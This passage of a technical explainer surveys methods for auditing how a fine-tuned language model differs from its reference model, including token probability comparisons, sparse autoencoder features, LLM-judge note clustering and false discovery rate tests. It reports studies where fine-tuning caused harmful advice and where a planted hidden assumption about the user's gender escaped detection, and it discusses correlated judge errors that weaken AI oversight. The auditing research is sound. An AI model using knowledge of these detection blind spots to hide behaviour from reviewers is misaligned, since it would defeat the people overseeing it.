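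Kempf and colleagues were disappointed because they wanted broader descriptions of behaviour, and they suggest that token-by-token methods may be inherently poor at producing them. But a consistent switch from bold text to headings is useful to know about for someone checking style.

The formula probably contributed to this result. A model's entropy tends to be very low at formatting marks, but it is usually higher where a favourite word might appear, because many other words are also plausible there. Suppose training raises the chance of "goblin" at some position from 0.1% to 1% and lowers the chances of all other words in proportion. The KL divergence is only 0.014, and with entropies of 2 the score is 0.0035, so even this tenfold increase would never reach the top of the list. Adding up log-ratios by word can reveal such a habit because it combines many small changes.

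The program also had only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, so its calculation would often have left out rare words.

### Grouping words by context

A word may become more likely in one kind of sentence and less likely in another, and a single sum for the word would hide both changes. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) groups words together with their contexts and looks for groups that one model predicts better than the other.

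Tjuatja and Neubig start from about 80 million words of existing text, including web pages, books, code and academic papers. They represent each word by a list of 768 numbers for its meaning in context, plus the probabilities the two models gave it. They then train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that breaks each list into a few active features out of 3,000. For each feature, they collect up to 50 words that activate it most strongly, and they keep the feature if the models' probabilities for those words differ enough. A language model labels each group of words, and the researchers correct or discard bad labels.

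There were 26 such groups for Llama 2 and its chat version. The chat version was better at predicting 17 of them, including stylistic features of narratives and certain grammatical constructions, although it was worse at predicting the text as a whole. An overall average would have hidden these strengths.

Tjuatja and Neubig checked whether the groups reflect what models write. They picked eight strings, such as tabs, commas and "https", from their comparison of Llama 2 with another model family, OLMo 2, and counted them in 500 texts that each model had written freely. Six of the eight strings differed significantly in the predicted direction, but only three would remain significant after a correction for testing eight strings. The check modestly supports the method, though it compared two model families instead of a tuned model with its reference model.

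BehaviorBox has a more basic limitation as a detector of tics, because it only records how well each model predicted the words in the text. A model that overuses "delve" will predict the word well wherever a person wrote it, but the method doesn't record the many places where the model would have written "delve" and the person didn't. Running BehaviorBox on the tuned model's own answers would address this. Tjuatja and Neubig also warn that combining token probabilities into word probabilities can add noise, especially when the models split words differently.

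### What access the comparison needs

A developer with both checkpoints can get all the probabilities by running each model once over the text, which takes less compute than having the reference model write its own answers. Anyone can do the same with models whose weights are public. Diff Mining also requires both models to use the same tokenizer, which a tuned model and its base model normally do.

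Outsiders studying a commercial model have fewer options, because some companies provide probabilities for only the top few tokens and others provide none. *LLMbench* (2026), a tool for reading two models' answers side by side, has a setting that greys out services without token probabilities. When probabilities are available, the tool leaves a word unmarked if the model gave it a probability above about 70%, and a reader can click on any word to see the alternatives.

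The easiest habits to find this way depend on a single choice, such as an opening word, a heading instead of bold text, a disclaimer, or another paragraph where the reference model would have stopped. A favourite word also shows up if a program adds up the word's log-ratios over enough text. Padding and repeated story plots are harder to find because they may slightly raise the probabilities of many different words without putting any of them near the top of a list ranked by log-ratio. Even a very high log-ratio on "However" only shows a reviewer where to start reading, and the habit may not become clear until several paragraphs later.

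## Describing differences in sentences instead of words

When "However" tops a list of changed tokens, a reviewer still has to work out how the tuned model uses it. Two other methods describe differences in sentences. Both compare two models' answers to the same prompts and produce hypotheses, such as "model A uses tables more than model B", that someone can check on new answers. In note clustering, a language model compares the answers one pair at a time and writes notes, which a program sorts into recurring themes. In feature counting, a program tags every answer with the concepts it contains, from a set of tens of thousands of concepts, and reports those whose frequency differs most between the models.

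### Taking notes on each pair

In note clustering, Kempf and colleagues first have Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, read a prompt with both answers and write a note on each difference, stating which answer shows the property more strongly. A program then replaces the models' names with a placeholder, so that "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" count as notes on the same subject. It converts each note into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and groups nearby notes. Gemini summarises each group in one testable sentence. Finally, the program looks up the original names and drops any group in which fewer than 65% of the notes name the same model.

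Suppose 120 notes mention a closing offer of help, and 96 of them (80%) name the tuned model. The program then turns the group into the hypothesis "the tuned model offers further help more often". If only 70 named the tuned model, the program would drop the group.

The size of a group depends on how often the note-taker mentioned a difference, which may be less often than the difference occurred. If one answer is twice as long as the other and also contains the phrase "little goblin", the note may mention only the length.

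*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compared an earlier version of the method with human readers. In previous research, 200 annotators compared answers by people with answers by GPT-3.5, which led to a list of ten observations. The automated method found most of them, including that GPT-3.5 was more formal and wrote longer answers. It missed that GPT-3.5 sometimes made up facts, and that GPT-3.5 kept to the literal question while people strayed from it. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that the note-taker, GPT-4o, missed these differences because they are weaknesses of GPT models. This is a reason to be wary of using a note-taker from the same family as the tuned model.

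### What a sparse autoencoder does

Feature counting relies on a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the kind of network that BehaviorBox uses to group words. When a language model reads text, it represents each token internally as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. The list holds information about the token and its context, but a single number usually responds to many unrelated concepts. An SAE is a separate, smaller network that translates the list into features that are easier to interpret.

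It has two parts. The encoder turns the activations x into feature values z, and the decoder uses z to rebuild the activations as closely as it can. If x̂ is the rebuilt list, training minimises:

loss = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt list. The second penalises feature values other than zero, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Another common design has no such penalty and instead sets all but the K largest feature values for each token to zero. Either way, the network has to describe each token with a few features out of a very large set, and in practice many of the features each represent a single concept. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic were among the first to apply the technique to language models.

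The features have no names after training, so a language model labels each one. It compares passages where the feature is active with passages where it isn't, then describes what the first group has in common.

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used an SAE that the company Goodfire had trained on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, while the model processed chatbot conversations. Of the SAE's 65,536 features, 61,521 came with labels. One is "model is stuck in repetitive output loop", which describes something reviewers look for. On average, only 121 features are active at a time, according to an earlier account of the work, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*.

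Researchers disagree about how useful SAEs are. In two large evaluations, SAEs did worse than simple methods at detecting a given concept in a text, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research lower priority as a result. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that these tests covered only concepts that someone had named in advance. Asking a language model "does this text mention dogs?" works well, but someone has to think of dogs first. An SAE can list concepts that nobody thought to ask about. This suggests that a reviewer could use SAE features to find a candidate habit, then measure it with a word search or an LLM judge.

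### Counting concepts as if they were words

Jiang and colleagues run every answer, whichever model wrote it, through one "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B. They count a feature, which represents a concept, as present in an answer if it is active on at least one token. A feature's prevalence is the share of answers that contain it, just as for a word. The program subtracts each feature's prevalence in one model's answers from its prevalence in the other's and sorts the features by the difference.

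Concepts have an advantage over words because one concept can cover many wordings. Suppose the reference model opens 1% of its answers with "Of course!", 1% with "Certainly!" and 1% with "Happy to help!", and training raises each to 4%. Counting phrases would show three small increases, while a feature for eager agreement would rise from 3% to 12%. In principle, features can also separate two uses of one word, such as the literal and metaphorical mentions of frogs in OpenAI's investigation.

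Counting features also has the weaknesses of counting words. A longer answer is more likely to contain any given feature or word, so a model that starts writing longer answers will seem to have acquired many habits at once. Ranking features by the raw difference in prevalence favours common concepts, and Jiang and colleagues ignore differences of less than three percentage points. Outside the Nerdy personality, goblins probably appeared in less than 3% of ChatGPT's answers, so this cutoff would have excluded even a feature specific to goblins.

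One clear advantage of a word count is that it covers every word in the text, while a feature count covers only the concepts the SAE has learned. When Jiang and colleagues tried a smaller SAE with about 16,000 features, it failed to reveal a link they had planted between Croatian text and emojis. None of its labels mentioned Croatian or Slavic languages.

To turn features into sentences, the program selects up to 200 features with the largest differences. A language model relabels them using answers from the comparison and merges overlapping ones into at most ten hypotheses. An LLM judge then checks every answer for each hypothesized property. A hypothesis counts as valid if the share of answers with that property differs between the models by more than one percentage point.

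### Finding differences the researchers had planted

Jiang and colleagues first tested the method on texts whose differences they already knew. They had GPT-4o rewrite 500 chatbot responses in 13 tones, such as friendly or casual, and compared each rewritten set with the originals. They also compared descriptions of films in one genre with descriptions of other films. GPT-5 then scored the labels of the top five features against the true difference, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for neither. The average score was 0.8 for tones and 0.75 for film genres.

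They also gave both sets of texts to GPT-5 and asked for the main difference in one sentence. This approach scored 0.78 for tones and 0.90 for genres. Features can recover a known difference, but on this test they did about as well as asking GPT-5 directly for tones, and worse for genres. The test was also fairly easy because the researchers had rewritten every answer in the new tone, and a tic in 2% of answers would be much harder to find.

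A person has to look at the text because some labels are hard to interpret. The top feature for the "casual" tone had a clear label, "Casual/cool slang and informal speech patterns". But for the "organized" tone, the top three features in the earlier version of the experiment included "Qt framework and Q-prefixed technology terms". The rewritten answers had probably put "Q:" in front of questions, but someone would have to read them to be sure. The same account describes a feature labelled "black holes" that simply responds to the word "black", and 537 features that share the label "Offensive request from the user".

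### What each method costs

Feature counting used about one-eighth to one-half as many tokens as methods in which a language model takes notes on every pair. Jiang and colleagues tried two such methods, one that summarises the notes in batches and one that clusters them. The table shows how many millions of tokens each method processed to generate its hypotheses.

| Comparison | Feature counting | Notes, summarised | Notes, clustered |
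|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, each against nine others | 3.5 | 25.3 | 27.5 |
| A fine-tuned model against its predecessor | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| One model with and without an added system prompt | 7.4 | 15.4 | 13.3 |

Tagging saves the most work when there are many models to compare, because the reader model tags each model's answers once and the program can reuse the tags, while note-taking has to start again for every new comparison. A reviewer who compares one tuned model with one reference model would save only about half. A developer with ten checkpoints would save more, since there are 45 possible pairs but only ten sets of answers to tag.

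Jiang and colleagues also found larger differences, on average, with features than with notes when they compared one model with nine others. When they compared only two models, the hypotheses from features covered about as many answers as those from notes, or slightly fewer. Kempf and colleagues, who compared two models at a time using an improved form of note clustering, also found the methods about equally accurate. So for comparing a tuned model with its reference model, the choice of method depends mostly on what kind of description the reviewer wants.

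### Habits in released models

Jiang and colleagues then looked for unknown habits in ten models' answers to 1,000 chat prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro opened with "Of course!", "Certainly!" or something similar most often, 50.9 percentage points ahead of the next model. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, led in its use of tables by 38.1 points.

One of their comparisons was between the chat model Vicuna-7B and LLaVA-Next, a version of it that developers fine-tuned to handle images. In text conversations, LLaVA-Next had begun to insert stray words such as "everybody" and "nobody". One refusal to write explicit content ended with "nobody likes a dirty talker". The share of answers in which the judge found such oddities was 8.6 percentage points higher for LLaVA-Next than for Vicuna. A reviewer would want to know about this side effect, because it has nothing to do with images and no developer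 would have asked for it.

They also tracked habits across five OpenAI models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. They kept only features whose frequency rose with every release, relabelled the 50 that grew most between the first model and the last, and had a judge check the new descriptions. Hyphenated compounds, list-like layouts and explanations that weigh trade-offs all became more common. Offers of further help tailored to the user's question began with GPT-4.1.

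Requiring a rise at every release filters out a lot of noise, but it also excludes any habit that comes and goes. "Goblin" became common in a few releases and then faded, so this requirement would have excluded it if the series had included the later models.

Some habits depend on the prompt, so Jiang and colleagues also looked for features of prompts and answers that increasingly went together. The program narrowed billions of possible pairs to about 70, and the researchers picked one largely because it interested them. It suggested that newer models were more likely to describe objects as if they were alive when asked to play a character. To test this, the researchers wrote 185 role-play prompts with GPT-4o's help, and GPT-5 described objects this way almost every time.

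### The source of "I hope it is correct"

Looking for features that occur together can also reveal a tic's source in the training data. Jiang and colleagues did this with 10,000 of the fine-tuning examples for Tülu 3, whose training data is public. When a prompt had features for mathematics, lists and LaTeX (a notation for formulas), the response had features for "hope" unusually often. The researchers read the examples and found maths solutions that ended with "I hope it is correct".

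The sentence came from the prompt used to generate the data. *Tulu 3* (2024) reproduces that prompt, which instructs a language model to write solutions with exactly this ending.

The researchers then tested whether Tülu had learned to write the sentence. They wrote new prompts that varied in five ways and found that the model tended to write it when a problem had several parts and involved a character, even for some coding questions. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same base model, never did. The instructions for writing the maths problems in Tülu's training data required a problem about a given persona and allowed up to two sub-problems, so the model had apparently learned to associate the sentence with problems like these.

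OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data for "goblin" because it already suspected the word, but Jiang and colleagues had no particular phrase to search for. They also gave the same data to a language model in batches of 1,000 examples and asked it to find correlations. None of the 100 correlations it suggested was this one.

A phrase count would probably have found the sentence too, because its wording is always the same. But the count would not have shown which prompts trigger the sentence, and that clue connected the tic with the instructions for the maths problems.

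### Scoring a hypothesis

Kempf and colleagues generate hypotheses from two models' answers to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Because a well-written hypothesis can still be wrong, they test each one on answers to 500 other prompts. For each pair of answers, an LLM judge picks the one that shows the hypothesized property more strongly, or picks neither. The judge isn't told which model the hypothesis names, and the program shuffles the order of the answers.

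If the judge picks the model named in the hypothesis in c of n pairs and the other model in w pairs, then:

frequency = (c + w) / n

accuracy = c / (c + w)

Frequency measures how often the property comes up, and accuracy measures how reliably it identifies the right model. An accuracy of 50% is no better than chance. Earlier work combined them into one score, (c − w) / n, which equals frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). Kempf and colleagues give an example of what this score hides, shown here as counts for 500 pairs.

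| Hypothesis | Named model | Other model | Neither | Frequency | Accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare but reliable | 50 | 0 | 450 | 10% | 100% | 0.10 |
| Common but weak | 275 | 225 | 0 | 100% | 55% | 0.10 |

The rare property could be a tic that only one model has, while the common one is a slight tendency that someone reading the answers would hardly notice.

Frequency differs from prevalence because the judge must apply four tie-breakers before it may answer "neither". For a broad property such as "clear formatting", it therefore picks one of the two answers in most pairs, even when they barely differ. Neither number shows whether a difference is statistically significant. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects* adds a significance test for each hypothesis.

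### Harmful advice in 3.4% of pairs

Kempf and colleagues first compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Such training can make a model give harmful advice on other subjects too. Both methods detected this effect. Note clustering produced the hypothesis that the fine-tuned model "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful", with an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%.

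That frequency corresponds to about 17 of the 500 pairs, and the judge picked the fine-tuned model in all of them. Someone who read 50 random pairs would have had a nearly one in five chance of seeing no example. The best hypothesis from feature counting described advice that was potentially harmful or went against common practice, often presented as an overly confident solution. This description fitted more answers, so its frequency was higher, at 17.2%. Its accuracy was 96.5%.

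Only note clustering revealed that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter. Kempf and colleagues confirmed this by counting tokens, finding that the average had fallen from 495.8 to 68.1. A reviewer who routinely compares average lengths would have found this without either method. The shorter answers also make the rest of the comparison harder to interpret, since a model that writes one-seventh as much has far less room for tables, caveats or stock phrases.

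### A hidden assumption that both methods missed

For the second comparison, Kempf and colleagues used a version of Google's gemma-2-9b-it that had been fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Neither method detected this assumption. Both showed that the fine-tuned model gave shorter answers and sometimes repeated itself, and note clustering also showed that it made up facts. These were real side effects of the fine-tuning.

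The fine-tuned model made the intended assumption when Kempf and colleagues asked it questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?", but people in WildChat rarely ask such questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated only 57 of the 1,000 prompts as likely to reveal an assumption about gender. Kempf and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each of these 57 prompts from both models. Fewer than 7% of either model's answers assumed a female user, and the difference between the models was not significant. A larger test with 513 suitable prompts gave the same result.

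In the original comparison, each model answered each prompt once. At a rate below 7%, the 57 suitable prompts would have produced fewer than four answers that made the assumption. The original model would have produced about as many, so there was no real difference for either method to find.

The judge would also have struggled to confirm the right hypothesis. When two answers about packing for Morocco both advised modest clothing, "especially for women", the judge classified one as assuming a female user and the other as neutral. Two versions of Gemini disagreed about which model assumed a female user more often in English.

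The choice of prompts therefore limits what a comparison of outputs can find. WildChat is a sensible choice for finding habits that appear in everyday use. To find a habit tied to particular situations, a reviewer has to include prompts that create those situations, such as the Nerdy system prompt in OpenAI's case. This is difficult when nobody suspects the habit, but a reviewer can at least cover a wide range of subjects, personalities and kinds of user.

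Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might have revealed the assumption. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compare two models' activations directly, using a relative of the SAE. In a synthetic test, their version found more of the concepts unique to one model than the standard design did, but it also produced more false alarms.

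### More tables in Gemini

The third comparison, between the stable and preview versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, most resembles a reviewer's ordinary work because nobody had planted a behaviour. Both methods detected that the preview version used more tables. Kempf and colleagues confirmed this with a pattern search, which found tables in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview version's. LaTeX equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. Feature counting detected the extra mathematical notation directly, while note clustering produced only indirect evidence of it, in hypotheses about what the stable version lacked.

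The hypothesis about tables had an accuracy of 96.5% and a frequency of 11.4%, close to what the pattern search had found. But average accuracy across hypotheses was only 63.4% for note clustering and 72.3% for feature counting, compared with more than 87% in the two comparisons with fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning on one narrow task leaves obvious traces, while two releases of a commercial model may differ in many small ways. A reviewer's results will probably be closer to those for Gemini.

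### "Uses the pipe character" or "uses tables"

The two methods produced hypotheses about the same change in Gemini at different levels of abstraction. Note clustering produced the hypothesis that the preview version "uses tables to present organized and structured information". The hypothesis from feature counting was that it used more Markdown table syntax, "specifically the pipe (|) and hyphen (-) characters". When Kempf and colleagues had three language models rate how abstract each hypothesis was from 1 to 5, the note-clustering hypothesis scored 3.0 and the feature-counting one 1.33. Their comparison of next-word probabilities had also produced mostly low-level findings.

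A specific finding is easy to check. A program can count pipe characters in a million answers with very little compute and repeat the count for every new checkpoint. But pipes also occur in computer code, and a reviewer has to realise that they indicate tables. "Uses tables" describes what a reader would see, and a program can still count the tables.

Claims can also be too general. Another hypothesis about the preview version was that it "explicitly structures its responses using clear formatting, headings, and distinct sections". This hypothesis had a frequency of 87.4% but an accuracy of only 70.0%. Its combined score would be 0.35, well above the 0.11 for the hypothesis about tables, although it gives a developer much less to act on.

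Jiang and colleagues' results show that a vague description can hide a large difference between models. For GPT-OSS-120B, the hypothesis from clustered notes mentioned only tables, and the judge found a lead of 34.6 percentage points. The hypothesis from summarised notes combined tables with numbered sections and clear headings, and its lead was only 7.7 points, probably because other models use headings too. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the feature-based description named "Of course!" and "Certainly!" and had a lead of 50.9 points. The closest description from clustered notes, "conversational, engaging, and often reassuring or appreciative opening remarks", had a lead of 13.1 points.

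For some behaviour, the general description is clearly better. One feature-based hypothesis about the Qwen model was that it used more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences that encouraged harmful actions. A reviewer who took this literally might focus on the conjunctions instead of the harmful advice.

Kempf and colleagues also had the language models rate how interesting each hypothesis was, and both descriptions of the tables got 1 out of 5, the lowest score. The researchers had told the models to penalise purely stylistic differences unless they clearly mattered. That is reasonable when looking for dangerous behaviour, but a reviewer who sorted by this score to look for tics would find them at the bottom of the list.

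### What people still have to check

Kempf and colleagues write that manual verification of high-impact hypotheses "remains essential" because LLM judges can be unreliable. They also say that neither method has been tested enough to serve as a safety audit on its own. Their scores cover only the hypotheses a method produced, so a method could score well and still miss the most important change.

However, a hypothesis can make the manual work much shorter. Reading all 500 held-out pairs at two minutes an answer would take more than 33 hours. A reviewer could check whether the advice the judge flagged was really harmful by reading only the 17 or so pairs in which the judge found it, which would take a little over an hour. But the reviewer would miss any harmful advice that the judge overlooked, so they should also read a random sample of the other pairs.

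## Testing whether a reported difference is real

A language model asked how two sets of answers differ will usually name a difference, even when none exists. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured how often such claims are wrong. They had language models look for patterns in a single model's behaviour, such as the kinds of prompt it answers without hedging words, and then tested each claim on 100 new outputs. When the language models used their own judgment instead of a statistical test, 40–95% of their claims were false on average, depending on the method.

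In the hedging task, a method that sampled answers across a fixed list of subjects produced an average of 7.5 claims per run, of which 1.1 held up. An agent that chose its own follow-up questions and kept a research log also averaged 7.5 claims, of which 6.2 held up.

The usual safeguard is to propose a difference from one set of texts and test it on another. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) used GPT-3 to propose differences from a few samples and a second model to check them on many more. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) used a similar pipeline to compare a model before and after a change, and also corrected for the number of claims tested.

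### From prompts to a tested claim

The pipeline first sorts prompts by subject into groups called contexts. Both models answer the same prompts, and in each context the pipeline sets aside some prompts, with all their answers, for testing. GPT-5 reads about 20 of the remaining answers from each model and writes one hypothesis about how the models differ.

A second language model, Qwen3-Next-80B, then reads the hypothesis and one held-out answer without being told which model wrote the answer. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the first model. The program repeats this for 80 to 400 answers per hypothesis, half from each of the two models being compared. If the hypothesis describes a real difference, the first model's answers should tend to score higher. Finally, GPT-5 sorts the hypotheses that pass into themes for a person to read.

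The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the scores separate the models. It is the chance that a randomly chosen answer from the first model scores higher than a randomly chosen answer from the second, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose three answers from the reference model score 80, 60 and 40, and three from the tuned model score 70, 30 and 20. The reference model's answer scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78.

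The Mann–Whitney test gives the probability of an AUC at least this high if the scores had nothing to do with which model wrote the answer. Four of the 20 ways to divide these six scores between the two models give an AUC of 0.78 or more, so the probability is 20%. With 60 answers from each model, an AUC this high would occur by chance less than once in a million tests.

### Limiting the share of false claims

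A run can test 135 hypotheses. Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, as for word lists, would keep the chance of even one false alarm to at most 5%. Pope and colleagues instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false hypotheses among those that pass. With a limit of 5%, a list of 40 validated hypotheses should contain, on average, at most about two false ones.

The program uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values of the M hypotheses from smallest to largest and gives the i-th a threshold of 5% × i/M. The program then finds the largest p-value that is within its threshold and accepts that hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values. The table shows five invented hypotheses.

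| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Accepted | Accepted if every threshold were 5%/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | yes | no |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | yes | no |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.04 | no | no |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.05 | no | no |

The procedure's guarantee can fail when the tests depend on one another. Pope and colleagues limit this problem by testing each hypothesis on answers from its own context. The problem is more serious for a reviewer who tests dozens of overlapping hypotheses on the same answers. Madras and colleagues used a stricter version of the procedure that allows for any kind of dependence. It brought the false discovery rate down to around their 10% target, but it also reduced true findings by 36% on average, partly because half the samples were used for testing.

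### Recovering 36 planted personas

To see whether the pipeline could find a known difference, Pope and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with the same model instructed to answer like a certain kind of person, such as a narcissist or someone interested in art. They tried 36 personas, and statements about each persona formed one context. For each persona, they left out its own context and looked at the other 35. They repeated the whole test four times.

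In every run, at least one unrelated context produced a hypothesis that identified the persona. On average, 65% of the unrelated contexts did. The average AUC was 0.94 on held-out answers from the same context and 0.88 on answers from other contexts. An LLM judge decided whether each hypothesis matched the persona. On a sample of 60, the judge agreed with two of the researchers 83% and 77% of the time, and the two researchers agreed with each other 77% of the time.

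On average, 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses passed the blind test, but about a third of the contexts produced a hypothesis that passed without identifying the persona. These hypotheses usually described a related but vaguer trait, and their AUC still averaged 0.90. A high AUC shows that a description helps tell two models apart, but a better description may exist.

Like the rewritten tones in the test of feature counting, a prompted persona is a much stronger signal than a slight tic. When told to answer as a Hindu, the model cited the Vedas in response to a statement about same-sex attraction. Even so, some personas were identified less reliably than others. The one opposed to LGBTQ rights was identified in only 10% of unrelated contexts, probably because the model tended not to adopt it.

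### Side effects of three real changes

Pope and colleagues then examined three models changed in more realistic ways, using other people's methods. Their prompts were statements to agree or disagree with, openings of Wikipedia sentences to complete, and questions about common misconceptions. The table gives the number of hypotheses that passed, averaged over three runs.

| Change to the model | Statements (135 tested) | Sentence openings (50 tested) | Misconceptions (15 tested) |
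|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The misconception results are less secure than the others because the test treats repeated answers to the same question as independent. There were only 817 questions, so each model answered every question 20 to 100 times.

In reasoning distillation, a model learns from another model's written reasoning. The version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning worked through prompts step by step, as expected. It also rejected harmful ideas more consistently and more often described itself as an AI under human supervision. Pope and colleagues suggest that the Llama model picked up these tendencies from DeepSeek's training on human feedback.

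Some of the changes did not show up on a standard benchmark that records only whether a model agrees with a statement. On statements about narcissism, the probability of agreement changed by less than four percentage points, but the hypothesis had an AUC of 0.90. The original model gave blunt verdicts mixed with anecdotes and flattery, while the distilled one analysed the wording and its social consequences.

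Knowledge editing changes particular facts directly in a model's weights. After ten such edits, Llama 3 8B began turning prompts into questionnaires with rating scales. It also drifted into the politics of Belarus, Albania and the USSR, whatever the subject. One edit had made Tirana, Albania's capital, the answer to a question about where someone lived, which may explain part of this drift. The questionnaires may come from the format of the questions used for the edits. A ranked word count would probably also have listed "Albania", but it might not have shown that the model was turning prompts into questionnaires.

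The third model was a version of Llama 2 7B that its developers had trained to forget Harry Potter. None of the 135 hypotheses from the statements passed, even though the judge scored 400 answers for each one, compared with 120 for reasoning distillation. This is encouraging, because GPT-5 had proposed a difference in every context and the test rejected them all. Comparing two batches of answers from the same model would be a cleaner check, because every reported difference would have to be false, but Pope and colleagues don't report doing this.

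On the sentence openings, by contrast, the unlearned model more often left blanks or gave vague or wrong completions, although the effect was weak, with a highest AUC of 0.644. None of these hypotheses mentioned Harry Potter. A reviewer who used only the statements would have missed the damage.

### How a validated description can mislead

A real difference can be too small to matter. For the unlearned model on sentence openings, the hypotheses that passed the test had an average AUC of 0.59, so the judge would rank a random pair of answers correctly 59% of the time. The test also doesn't distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones, so a person still has to judge that, as OpenAI's staff had to with "goblin".

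Many hypotheses combine several claims. A hypothesis such as "The tuned model uses more tables, gives shorter answers and is less honest" could pass the test because of the tables alone. Pope and colleagues warn that passing doesn't make every clause accurate. The final themes are easier to read, but GPT-5 writes them after the test and they aren't tested separately. Reviewers should split any hypothesis they plan to act on into single claims and test each one on new answers.

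Claims about causes need a different experiment. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which an agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures whether the behaviour becomes more or less common. For example, if a request for a playful tone causes a model to mention goblins, removing that request should make the mentions rarer. Karvonen and colleagues treat the measured changes as evidence but not the agent's written explanations, many of which they expect to be incomplete or partly wrong.

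The judge may also share the proposer's mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate weaker models by accepting wrong answers the judges would have given themselves. Using a judge from another company, as Pope and colleagues did, may not prevent shared mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between LLM judges and a different kind of judging model.

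The blind test gives some protection against mistakes shared by the judge and the language model that described the difference, because it checks the judge's scores against which model wrote each answer. A shared mistake can't easily make two identical models look different, but it can lead both to mislabel a real difference. If both mistake British spelling for formality, the description "more formal" will pass the test when only the spelling has changed.

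Human raters provide a more independent check. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) selected 21 differences that had already passed a language model's test and paid about $1,500 in total for people to judge samples of the texts being compared. Thirteen of the differences passed, with the false discovery rate limited to 10%. Some of the other eight may still be real, since the human test used fewer than 200 samples for each difference.

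### Differences that never reach the list

The false discovery rate, like the scores that Kempf and colleagues use, covers only reported differences, not missed ones. The number of differences reported depends heavily on which model is the judge. For knowledge editing, an average of 29.3 hypotheses per prompt set passed with Qwen as the judge, compared with 16.7 with GPT-5-nano and 14.0 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

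Some differences are never proposed because the program proposes a more obvious one instead. Zhong and colleagues planted two differences in each pair of text collections, one for the program to find and a more obvious one as a distraction. The program's best hypothesis named the right difference at most 27% of the time, even when GPT-4 proposed the hypotheses and had a description of what to look for. Without that description, it named the right one 15% of the time. Newer models would probably do better, but Pope and colleagues' pipeline also writes only one hypothesis per context, so a tic could easily be left out.

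Their settings make tics even harder to find. They told GPT-5 to focus on content more than style or formatting, and they cut answers off at 112 tokens, which would remove most closing lines. A reviewer could change both settings, but rare habits would still be easy to miss. A tic in 1% of answers has only an 18% chance of appearing in a batch of 20, and when it does appear, it usually appears just once.

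Even a correct hypothesis about a rare tic might fail the test. Suppose the tic appears in a share a of the tuned model's answers and b of the reference model's, and the judge always recognises it but scores all other answers at random. The AUC is then:

AUC = 0.5 + (a − b)/2

The weakest hypotheses that passed had an AUC of about 0.57, which corresponds to a gap of 14 percentage points. A tic that rises from 0% to 5% of answers gives an AUC of only 0.525. In 200 answers from each model, a word search would find about ten answers with that tic from one model and none from the other. A split that large would occur by chance about once in a thousand tests. So when a hypothesis names a word or phrase, counting it is a better test than asking a judge.

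To estimate what the pipeline misses, developers could insert the same phrase into 1%, 5% and 20% of one model's answers and record the lowest rate at which the pipeline reports it. Pope and colleagues report a cost of about nine cents to propose and test each hypothesis, so a run of 200 would cost about $18, plus the cost of generating the answers.

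## Grouping outputs that lie far from the reference model's

A small random sample of responses will usually miss a rare verbal tic, and clustering helps choose a better sample. A program sorts thousands of responses into groups of similar ones, and a person reads a few from each group, starting with the groups that have grown most compared with the reference model's outputs.

### Choosing a few responses from each group

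The program first converts each response into an embedding, as in note clustering. It then takes the tuned model's highest-reward responses and groups the ones that lie close together. Finally, it assigns each of the reference model's responses to the nearest group and compares the groups' shares.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 responses from each model to the same prompts.

| Group | Tuned model, highest reward | Reference model | Ratio |
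|---|---|---|---|
| Plain explanations | 600 | 680 | 0.9 |
| Answers with code | 280 | 290 | 1.0 |
| Refusals | 40 | 28 | 1.4 |
| Answers ending in several good wishes | 80 | 2 | 40 |

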